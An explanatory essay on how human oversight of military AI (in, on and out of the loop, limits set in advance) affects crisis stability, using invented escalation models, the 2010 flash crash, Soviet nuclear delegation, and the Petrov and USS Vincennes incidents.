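# Human oversight of military AI and the stability of conflict

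## What counts as meaningful human oversight, and what counts as a stable conflict?

Human oversight of military AI is any arrangement by which people direct, approve, supervise or stop what a military AI system does. Armed forces use such systems to sort sensor data, propose targets, steer munitions and, in some cases, carry out an attack from detection to impact. Most public debate about oversight concerns the legal and ethical questions of who is responsible for a wrongful death and whether a machine may kill at all. Two other questions are whether oversight makes a war less likely to start or spread, and whether it helps or hinders a country that is defending itself. Answering either requires ideas from two literatures that developed separately, one about control over weapons and the other about the stability of relations between armed rivals.

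### Weapons, advice and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), and it covers ordinary equipment that has been in service for decades. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that the weapon uses sensors to collect information about its surroundings and strikes when that information matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The shared definition has not settled which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions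 Don't Need an Overhaul*, still describes a field in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists these systems among the military uses of AI that worry it most, partly because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong (automation bias).

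Many weapons fall between the two. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has chosen. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, such a weapon is "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator chose the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not, so the same missile is semi-autonomous when sent after a particular column and autonomous when sent after any tank of a given model in a valley.

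Writers usually describe the human's position in relation to "the loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches the system attack by itself and can stop it. A human out of the loop (some writers say "off") has no part after activation.

An imaginary air-defence battery guards an air base 40 kilometres from a disputed border. It has a radar, a computer that classifies whatever the radar picks up, and interceptor missiles. Both countries are on alert. One night, a two-seat patrol jet from the neighbouring state, flying low in bad weather, crosses the border by mistake. It is travelling at 250 metres a second, roughly the speed of a cruise missile, and the computer classifies it as a cruise missile. A real missile on that course would reach the base 160 seconds after crossing the border. The jet's crew notice their error after 40 seconds, ten kilometres past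 the border, and turn back.

With an officer in the loop, the computer recommends a launch and waits for approval. An interceptor needs perhaps half a minute to reach its target, which leaves the officer about two minutes to decide. If the officer waits even one minute, they will see the track turn round and can log a false alarm. But if they approve at once, because the screen shows a missile and there have been threats all week, the interceptor will kill the aircraft's crew.

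If the officer is on the loop instead, the battery launches twenty seconds after it classifies a track as hostile unless somebody presses a stop key. The officer has the same screen and the same doubts, but must now act on them within twenty seconds, and the jet does not turn until the fortieth second. The same hesitation that saved the crew in the first case now lets the battery launch and kill them.

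With everyone out of the loop, the battery launches within a second or two, and its own crew learn of the supposed attack only when they hear the launch. Only settings chosen beforehand can protect the jet. Under delegation within limits, people fix the place, period, target type and amount of force in advance, and the machine acts alone inside those limits. Suppose the commander had confined automatic fire to the hours between midnight and four, to fast, low objects within 15 kilometres of the base, and to four interceptors, after which the battery stops and waits. The stray jet never comes nearer than 30 kilometres, so the battery doesn't fire, even with nobody at the console. The drawback is that against a real missile, the battery starts shooting only a minute before impact and may get one attempt instead of several.

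A single weapon can operate in all these ways. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds and can meet several of the official American definitions depending on its mode. The mode can also affect whether a new weapon needs special approval. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials, but the US Department of Defense exempts supervised systems that protect a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack, provided they are for use only against equipment. The border battery with an officer on the loop would fit that exemption. As the case of the two people in the jet shows, restricting a system to equipment does little to protect people when it misclassifies a target.

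DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should give up this vocabulary. DiNapoli points out that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Likewise, the officer who switched the battery to automatic at midnight was in the loop for that decision. DiNapoli's stronger objection is that the labels set no threshold of quality, so a person who approves every launch by reflex counts as in the loop. The labels are still useful for describing who must do what before a shot, but not for judging whether the person makes a difference.

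### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a British argument over autonomous weapons. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had judged that step lawful if the system could apply the laws of war. The campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It reasoned that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so "human control" excludes nothing unless it is defined further. The group asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. The operator should have adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed this object, and the likely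 effects; a human should start the attack by a positive action; and the people responsible should be accountable for the result. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36 and complains that the group gave little more than a passing idea of what it meant.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), issued five months before Article 36's paper, required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept the sentence. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in the United Nations talks and thought any change would have been very significant. The Arms Control Association objected that neither version defines "appropriate".

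Article 36 wants a person to act in each attack, whereas the American sentence sets a requirement for a weapon's design and doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or when someone should exercise it. A commander who studies the air traffic, sets the battery's limits and switches it to automatic has exercised judgment over the use of force, arguably at an appropriate level for missile defence. But the commander fails Article 36's test once the battery launches an interceptor without a person acting.

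Later wordings have mostly been attempts at compromise. Britain's 2022 policy rejects systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this position in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* but regretted the lack of detail. By 2025 the UN expert group had moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood thinks was probably because some states found "meaningful human control" too political. That older phrase is still in use, and appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November.

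### Four tests of control

In practice, the effect of human oversight on a conflict's stability depends on whether the person could have changed what happened. To do so, the person needs information, time, authority and the technical means to intervene.

If the console shows only the words "cruise missile", the officer has no grounds to disagree. To question the label, the officer needs information such as the raw track, the flight plans of the neighbour's aircraft and some knowledge of what the classifier tends to confuse. The US Department of Defense partly addresses this by requiring interfaces that trained operators readily understand and that give transparent feedback on the state of the system.

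Human oversight is meaningful only if the time allowed for a decision is long enough for the necessary information to arrive. If a call to a neighbouring country's air traffic control takes ninety seconds, a twenty-second veto window is too short, however alert the officer is. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that designers and users may have to limit autonomous systems to human speed, because people cannot control a system that runs faster than they can intervene.

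Authority is easy to overlook because the hardware doesn't show it. If a standing order obliges the officer to engage every track that the computer marks as hostile, the officer has no decision to make, even with a button, two minutes and an excellent display. The officer needs the authority to refuse as well as to fire, and must be able to hold fire on a reasonable doubt without expecting to lose a career over it.

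Technical means are the stop key and everything that makes it work, including the wiring, the radio link if the officer sits elsewhere, and a way to destroy an interceptor already in flight. Electronic warfare, which jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals that weapons and their operators depend on, can take these means away when they are needed.

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. The battery with the twenty-second veto may give its operator enough information, authority and means, but still fail because it gives too little time. A person who has all four has meaningful human control in the sense that matters for escalation, whatever the mode is officially called.

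### Can limits set before launch be control?

Wood argues that meaningful control does not require a person to be present during the attack, though the tests seem to demand it. Requiring human input in every attack would forbid anti-missile systems and the active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which often work with nobody in or on the loop and to which hardly anyone objects. Wood considers such a standard a disguised ban. People don't hold ordinary weapons to it either. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot control where the fragments go.

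People control such weapons through decisions made beforehand, and Wood claims that autonomous weapons let them decide a good deal. Hardware sets hard limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Deployers choose where and when the weapon operates and what its sensors must agree on before it attacks. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration, and so can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful commander keeps it away from building sites, or uses it over farmland only at night, when tractors are not in use. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and holds that meaningful control lies in the policy loop.

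Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" when it carries out an intention that its user has thought through, and a system "will-offloading" when its user defers to it. A decision-support system can easily be will-offloading even if a human approves every strike, because its recommendation comes first and frames all the thinking that follows. On this view, a commander who has set tight limits on an unsupervised weapons battery may have more control over it than an officer has over a decision-support system whose recommendations he always approves.

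Wood requires that the deployer understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and that the system not keep learning in the field. Wood's discussion also assumes that people act in good faith. Opponents still reject the conclusion. Article 36 says that setting the parameters of a mission is "clearly not sufficient". Grounded Curiosity also argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control in use. It cites a 2020 study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that called for a combination of controls, of which limits on the weapon's parameters were one.

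Much of this dispute is about the purpose of control. Wood is mainly concerned with responsibility, and even says that a person who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control of the rifle and is using it with gross negligence. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it is too weak a standard for judging whether a crisis will get out of hand, since a negligent shot across a border does the same harm whether or not somebody is answerable for it. That judgement depends on whether the limits would have stopped the wrong shot. The 15-kilometre limit on the battery would have done so, but a rule that specified only "anything low and fast" would not.

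Limits set in advance can also become outdated. If the two governments agree at one in the morning to let a rescue aircraft through, a battery set at midnight will not take the agreement into account until someone updates it. Advance limits can therefore pass the four tests only if the person who set them knew what might enter the zone and the period is too short for the facts to change much. A commander can fairly claim to be in control when renewing the settings every hour, but not when leaving the battery on automatic for a month.

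### What makes a conflict stable

Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on surprise attack in the late 1950s described how two sides that want peace can frighten each other into war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) builds on Schelling's work and uses the wider term "strategic stability" for a balance in which wars start or escalate only by deliberate choice. War is still possible under this definition if at least one side wants it.

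Fear of an attack can make striking first look better than waiting. Let *L* be the damage a government expects if it waits and the enemy strikes first, and *F* the damage it expects if it strikes first and absorbs a weakened reply. Let *p* be the probability it gives to an enemy attack, and assume that waiting does no damage if no attack comes. The expected damage from waiting is then *pL*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds *F/L*. With invented figures of 100 for *L* and 40 for *F*, the threshold is 0.4. If the loss of the patrol jet raises the neighbour's estimate of an attack from 0.1 to 0.5, striking first looks better to the neighbour. The battery's owner can work this out too, and has to raise its own estimate of an attack.

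Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, makes a conflict more stable because it makes striking first almost as ruinous as waiting. *F* is then close to *L*, and the threshold is close to certainty.

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or extent, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Accidental escalation results from an error or malfunction, as when the unsupervised battery mistakes the jet for a missile. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act whose effect was misjudged. Suppose the commander, worried about the base, switches the battery to automatic and moves it ten kilometres forward. Nothing malfunctions, but the neighbour's intelligence service mistakes these changes for preparation for an attack, and the neighbour disperses its bombers. The distinction is less clear when an officer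 in the loop believes a false label and approves the launch, because the officer deliberately fires at what turns out to be the wrong target.

The forward move is also a small case of the security dilemma, in which steps that a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A defensive advantage exists when technology and geography make holding territory cheaper or easier than attacking, and it allows a state to wait and see. The second is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can arm itself without alarming others. The battery is hard to tell from an offensive weapon if its interceptors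 reach across the border, because they then threaten the neighbour's aircraft over the neighbour's own territory. Even a short-range battery can protect an army that is preparing to advance.

### Shooting down a missile and calming a crisis

A tactical defensive gain and a stabilising effect should therefore be assessed separately. When the battery destroys a real cruise missile, it protects the people on the base, which is a tactical gain. Whether the crisis is now safer depends on how the defence affects *F* and *L* on each side.

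If the battery protects aircraft on the ground that a surprise attack would otherwise destroy, but not the cities that retaliation would hit, it might cut *L* from 100 to 50 and leave *F* at 40. The owner's threshold for striking first then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and its leaders can wait through many alarms without striking. If the country instead builds a large shield that stops a quarter of a massed first strike but three quarters of a disorganised retaliation, *L* falls to 75 and *F* to 10, and the threshold drops to about 0.13. The shield works as designed and fewer people die whichever side strikes first, but the owner has more reason to start a war. The neighbour, now less able to retaliate, has more reason to expect a first strike.

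The human's position affects this calculation mostly through *p*. A battery that fires on stray jets gives the neighbour evidence of hostile intent, because the neighbour sees only the wreckage and cannot tell a faulty classifier from an order. Holding fire can have the opposite effect. If the officer in the loop lets an unidentified drone pass and it turns out to have been photographing the base, the defender has suffered a tactical loss, but the neighbour has no dead crew to avenge.

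## How can the speed of automated systems make a conflict escalate?

So far, only one side of the imaginary border has had an automated weapon. If that side's battery shot down the patrol jet, people on the other side would still need hours at least to find the wreckage, argue about what it meant and decide how to respond. The best-known warnings about speed concern a neighbour that has automated its response too. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon and at CNAS, calls the feared result a "flash war". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compares it with the sudden stock market crashes that trading algorithms have caused.

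The speed of automated systems could start or widen a war in three ways. Two systems could respond to each other's moves before anyone intervenes. Very fast attacks could give an advantage to whichever side strikes first. And a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours could loosen its control over nuclear weapons in advance. Only the first takes the decision away from people. In the other two, leaders act on what they expect the machines to do, so requiring an officer to approve each shot does not necessarily prevent either.

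The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed much of this argument in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the subject, bases the analysis on two characteristics of autonomous weapons, faster operation and less human control over battlefield choices. A weapon can have one without the other. A naval mine attacks without human control but may sit still for years, while a radar computer can classify a track in milliseconds and then wait for an officer to decide.

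### When machines answer machines

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer explain how a tactical advantage can lead to an unwanted war. They point out that a remotely controlled aircraft loses time while signals travel and while its operator thinks. An aircraft that needs no operator avoids both delays and can beat one that does. Armed forces will therefore keep people involved only where they can wait a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for thought. In combat between swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves, they often can't wait for either.

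A country that limits what it delegates to machines may loosen those limits if a rival delegates more. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre describes the same pressure on rivals, who "have to go faster to keep up".

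Altmann and Sauer then imagine a severe crisis in which two hostile swarms patrol close together. Each side's software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack. A swarm that waits may not survive, so its programmers have a reason to make it shoot early. It could fire because of a malfunction, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame. Once one swarm has fired, the other is under a real attack and its software responds correctly by firing back, so the fighting can grow without another mistake.

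Engineers cannot test in advance how two opposing militaries' automated systems will interact, because neither military will share its software with the other. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) adds that an enemy can exploit an algorithm whose behaviour it can predict. Each side therefore has a good reason to keep secret the information that would make the interaction safer.

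CNAS also uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "tight coupling", in which a failure in one part of a system spreads to the next with little slack to absorb it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the first chain of failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Their controls worked throughout, but they didn't know which action would help. Two opposing swarms would be coupled in a similar way, although nobody would have designed them as a single system and no control room would have instruments for both.

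During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, and people had time to doubt them, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow and Washington also had a hotline. Altmann and Sauer fear that military competition will remove this time for human judgment. They don't claim that swarms escalate every conflict, though. An enemy without autonomous weapons has no machines that would react automatically to a swarm.

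### How quickly replies add up

A simple model with invented numbers helps to separate speed from aggressiveness. Let *x*₀ be the force used in the opening shot, and suppose that each reply uses *g* times as much force as the act it answers. After *n* replies, the level of force is

*x*ₙ = *x*₀ × *g*ⁿ

If the machines reply every *r* seconds and a person can first intervene after *T* seconds, the machines make *n* = *T*/*r* replies before then. With a reply every two seconds and intervention possible after 60 seconds, *n* is 30. If each side answers with 20 per cent more force than it received, *g* is 1.2 and the level grows about 237-fold, so an exchange that began with one missile reaches salvos of about 237. If each side answers with 20 per cent less, *g* is 0.8 and the level falls to about a thousandth of where it started, which in practice means the shooting has stopped.

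The machines are equally fast in both cases, and no one intervenes in either, so the different outcomes come from the rules of reply. Speed accelerates whatever tendency those rules already have, but does not cause escalation by itself. If the machines replied every second instead, force would grow about 56,000-fold in the first case, and the shooting would die down twice as fast in the second.

| Illustration | *g* | Replies before a person can intervene | Final level, starting from 1 |
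|---|---|---|---|
| Reply every 2 seconds, person after 60 | 1.2 | 30 | 237 |
| Reply every 20 seconds, person after 60 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Reply every 2 seconds, person after 20 | 1.2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Milder rules of reply | 1.05 | 30 | 4.3 |
| Each reply weaker than the last | 0.8 | 30 | 0.001 |

Human oversight can slow this process or lower *g*. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve each reply limits the exchange to three replies in the first minute. This delay gives people time to intervene, but it doesn't change *g*. If *g* stays at 1.2, the exchange still reaches 237 after ten minutes unless somebody stops it. Limits set in advance can lower *g*. A rule that the battery may never answer with more force than it has received keeps its own *g* at or below 1, even with nobody at the console.

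The two sides need not have the same *g*. If the neighbour's drones answer with 50 per cent more force than they receive and the battery answers with 40 per cent less, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. After 15 pairs, only about a fifth of the force is left. In this model, a cautious side can keep a conflict with a reckless one from escalating, but only by answering every attack with much less force than it received. Few commanders would accept that rule if they thought the attack was deliberate.

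Altmann and Sauer describe a real runaway exchange in online retail. In April 2011, the price-setting algorithms of two Amazon vendors reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The rise took weeks, and either vendor could have stopped it on any day, so oversight failed for lack of attention rather than time. One vendor eventually stopped it, and the episode did no harm because nobody bought the book.

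The model leaves out physical limits, such as how many weapons each side has and how long missiles take to fly. The border battery had a limit of four interceptors. If it fired first in an exchange with *g* at 1.2, it would reach that limit on its third salvo, eight seconds in. A reply every two seconds is plausible for jamming, cyber operations or drones at close range, but for long-range missiles it is plausible only if each side fires as soon as it detects a launch, without waiting to see whether anything is hit.

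### What the 2010 flash crash can and cannot tell armies

No flash war has been recorded. Johnson, in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), expects AI to make nuclear escalation more likely but calls the discussion "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavour". In 2026 Horowitz still found no empirical evidence that could decide between the rival claims about nuclear stability. Advocates of the flash war argument therefore rely heavily on the example of the stock market, where competing algorithms have interacted at high speed for years.

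On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to CNAS, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that an automated program had started the fall. The program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-frequency trading algorithms reacted and drove prices down. Other researchers have disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official at another regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash.

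According to all the competing analyses, automated trading made the crash worse. This supports the idea that *g* can exceed 1 when algorithms built by competitors interact. It is weaker evidence that algorithms will start a crisis by themselves, because a person who had learned how other traders' algorithms react may have triggered the crash. In a military version, an enemy or a third country would provoke two automated forces into fighting each other.

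Markets survive such episodes partly because of circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when prices move too fast. Altmann and Sauer credit them with preventing further collapse in 2010, and regulators strengthened them afterwards. CNAS reports that a handful trip on an average day and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Small runaway price moves are evidently still common, but the breakers keep them small without anyone having to react in milliseconds, because people wrote the stopping rule beforehand and can investigate the cause while trading is suspended.

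The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for the battlefield. Once the intensity of fighting passed a preset threshold, software would automatically narrow what AI systems were allowed to do, giving commanders time to assess the situation. In the model, this would stop the growth before *n* became large.

The comparison with markets fails because nobody can make both armies pause. As CNAS puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A stock exchange halts everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping while the others continue. But if only the border battery pauses, the neighbour's drones may keep coming. An enemy that discovered the threshold for a pause could also trigger it on purpose and then attack.

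A pause by one side could still end an exchange that began by mistake. If the neighbour's drones fire only in reply, they will stop firing once the battery does. But in a planned attack, the same pause lets the enemy fire unopposed. The battery's owner has to set the rule for pausing without knowing which case it will face. The right choice depends on how likely a false alarm is compared with a real attack, and on how much the base can lose during the pause. Mistakes in war, such as sinking a warship and killing its crew, are also harder to undo than a fall in a share price, which can recover within the hour.

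### Why a fast attack can reward the first mover

Speed also affects what leaders choose before any machine has fired. Suppose the government in the earlier example, whose threshold for striking first was 0.4, acquires a swarm that could wreck most of the enemy's launchers and airfields before their crews could respond. The damage the government expects to suffer if it strikes first might fall from 40 to 20, which would lower its threshold to 0.2. If the enemy has a similar swarm, its leaders are also more tempted to strike first, and each government has to take the other's temptation into account.

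Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to encourage premeditated attacks for three reasons: they spare the attacker's soldiers, they can be cheap, and swarms are hard to defend against because they can arrive from many directions at once. The first two make any attack more tempting, including a retaliatory one, but don't by themselves give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Altmann and Sauer concede that a weapon's cheapness doesn't necessarily make its use more likely, and base their argument on the three reasons combined.

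The advantage of striking first therefore depends on whether a swarm can destroy the enemy's means of reply. Fixed airfields and radars are vulnerable, much more so than thousands of cheap drones scattered among trucks and barns. A state that expects enough of its own swarm to survive an attack has less reason to use it early. Drone swarms could therefore make waiting safer or more dangerous, depending on how each side bases its forces.

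Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems and their supporting antennas and sensors. They think this possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if an attacker had little confidence of disarming its enemy. Horowitz doubts that AI will make such a disarming strike practical. To destroy a country's mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved again. Watching the seas for missile submarines would take a vast number of sensors, along with advances in batteries and electronics that AI alone won't provide. But a government that fears a disarming strike may act long before anyone knows whether Horowitz is right.

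How a human-approval requirement affects the temptation to strike first depends partly on whether both sides adopt it. If both sides need an officer's approval for every target, a surprise attack unfolds more slowly and the victim has longer to respond, so striking first gains less. If only one side has the requirement, its commanders may worry that the enemy will destroy their swarm while their officers are still deliberating. That worry could lead them to launch earlier in a crisis, unless they can protect their weapons well enough to wait.

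### Fear of losing before leaders can decide

Machine speed can help a country win a war sooner, but Horowitz warns in NTI's *Risky Business* that it can also bring a quicker defeat. A nuclear-armed government could fear losing its army, or its ability to give orders, before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that this fear could push the government towards riskier nuclear arrangements long before any defeat.

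Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. This protects the missiles from destruction on the ground, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Under pre-delegation, leaders give subordinates the authority to launch under stated conditions, so an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. But more people can then start a nuclear war, and a commander who has lost contact with the capital may know very little about what is happening. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on quick intuition, and that a leader in a hurry may be more willing to leave the judgment to an algorithm.

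Klare (2023) explains in *Assessing the Dangers* that the major powers use the same early-warning and communications links for conventional and nuclear forces because it is cheaper and more convenient. An attacker that disables those links to win a conventional battle may therefore appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. If automated attacks blind several sensors within minutes, the victim's leaders must guess the attacker's intention when they have the least information. This can lead to inadvertent escalation even if no machine has launched a nuclear weapon.

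Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. The Soviet system Dead Hand, or Perimeter, went further by automating the delegation. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on exactly how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational.

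According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the warning was real. Delegation can therefore reduce the danger from a false alarm while increasing the danger from an error or unauthorised act further down the chain of command. Launch on warning lacks this benefit because leaders must decide within minutes.

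A government could also automate nuclear launch as a deliberate threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against NATO countries that helped Estonia. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. All three experiments also gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automating the threat made it even more credible or effective, since fear of the consequences would not stop a machine from carrying it out. Members of the public thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but members of parliament did not. A survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, but the result suggests that a reckless government might see some benefit in giving up human control.

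### Why governments may resist the pressure

Horowitz raised the fear of rapid defeat in 2019 and set out several replies to it in 2026. One is that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional wars that go badly, so short deadlines and severe stress are not new to them. Even a very quick conventional defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence if the losing side can still retaliate. Horowitz makes an exception for cases where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a conventional campaign could then put the ability to retaliate at risk.

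Another reply is that fast machines can give people more time. An algorithm that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a leader longer to consider it carefully. In the model of replies, a person can then intervene earlier, so *T* falls even though the weapons are as fast as before. The benefit disappears if commanders use the extra time to launch sooner. The benefit also depends on the quality of the warning, and an algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks has to learn from simulated data because there is no large record of real attacks.

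Horowitz also argues that armed forces have their own reasons to keep control. They want their weapons to work, and the US military's adoption of AI is already held back in large part because it is hard to prove that AI is reliable in critical systems. Leaders also generally dislike having their choices restricted when a war might escalate. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

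The strength of these incentives depends on a state's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after being attacked. Horowitz expects governments to avoid dangerous uses of AI if they are confident they could retaliate, and to take more risks if they are not. A state with a small or exposed arsenal is also likely to fear a sudden disarming attack most, so the preference for human control may be weakest where a false alarm would do the most harm. Protecting such a state's ability to retaliate could do more to keep its leaders in charge of the launch decision than a promise that they will stay in charge.

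States that are reluctant to automate nuclear launch may still automate drones, jammers and air defences, because a mistake by one of these does far less harm and a delay of seconds can mean losing the weapon. Work's rule for the United States allowed delegation to machines in areas where events move faster than people can react. Automated exchanges are therefore most likely to begin at the conventional level. Whether they spread will depend on the limits each side has set on how its machines respond, and on how soon someone with the authority to stop the exchange understands what is happening.

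## Do people restrain escalation better than machines do?

Giving someone the authority to stop an exchange makes a conflict safer only if that person is inclined to stop it. Most arguments for human oversight rest on the assumption that people are so inclined. The officer at the border battery saved the patrol jet by waiting one minute, but a frightened officer could have fired within seconds, and a machine with a tighter rule would not have fired at all. The evidence on how people and machines behave consists of a few well-known incidents and a larger number of wargames, in which people or AI systems play out an imaginary crisis.

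### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system called Oko showed American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. As Horowitz recounts, he correctly reported a malfunction instead. Oko showed only five missiles, and Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The alarm included none of these reasons, so a machine that passed on every confident detection would have reported an attack.

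A false report might not have started a war. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation, and several more people would have had to believe it first. Petrov later told the BBC that the other officers on his team were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that he thought they would have raised the alarm. If he was right, Petrov's own character prevented a false report that night, and the rule that some officer had to check the screen would not have been enough by itself.

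Five years later, a crew with full control of its weapons made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook it for a fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and had a civilian transponder code, although the large screens did not show its altitude. The captain had a few minutes to decide, and gave the order himself. A US Navy inquiry found that the equipment had worked, and blamed stress and the crew's tendency to make what they saw fit the attack they expected.

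Iran did not accept that the shooting was a mistake. About two weeks later it agreed to a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and some historians think its leaders took the shooting as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. The error changed Iran's estimate of American intentions, just as the loss of the patrol jet changed the imaginary neighbour's estimate, but in Iran's case the change may have helped to end a war.

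People can also build their own fears into a machine. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed. The program's bias contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

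These cases show that a person can correct a machine's error and that a crew can misread a machine's correct data, but not how often either happens. Petrov and the *Vincennes* are famous because of what happened or nearly happened, and nobody has a comparable list of cases in which an operator rightly believed an alarm or a display showing no threat calmed a nervous crew. Nobody can test whether a different officer on duty in 1983 would have acted as Petrov did.

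Petrov also had less power to act than the captain of the *Vincennes*. He could only pass on an alarm or hold it back, while the captain could fire on his own reading of the evidence. To see why this matters, suppose that 10,000 harmless aircraft fly past the border battery and the computer mistakes ten of them for missiles. If no person has to approve launches, the battery fires at all ten. An officer who must approve each launch, and who catches eight of the ten mistakes, reduces that to two. (Whether eight is realistic depends on how far people trust a machine's advice.) If the same officer may also fire at aircraft that the computer has correctly labelled as harmless, and does so three times, the total rises to five.

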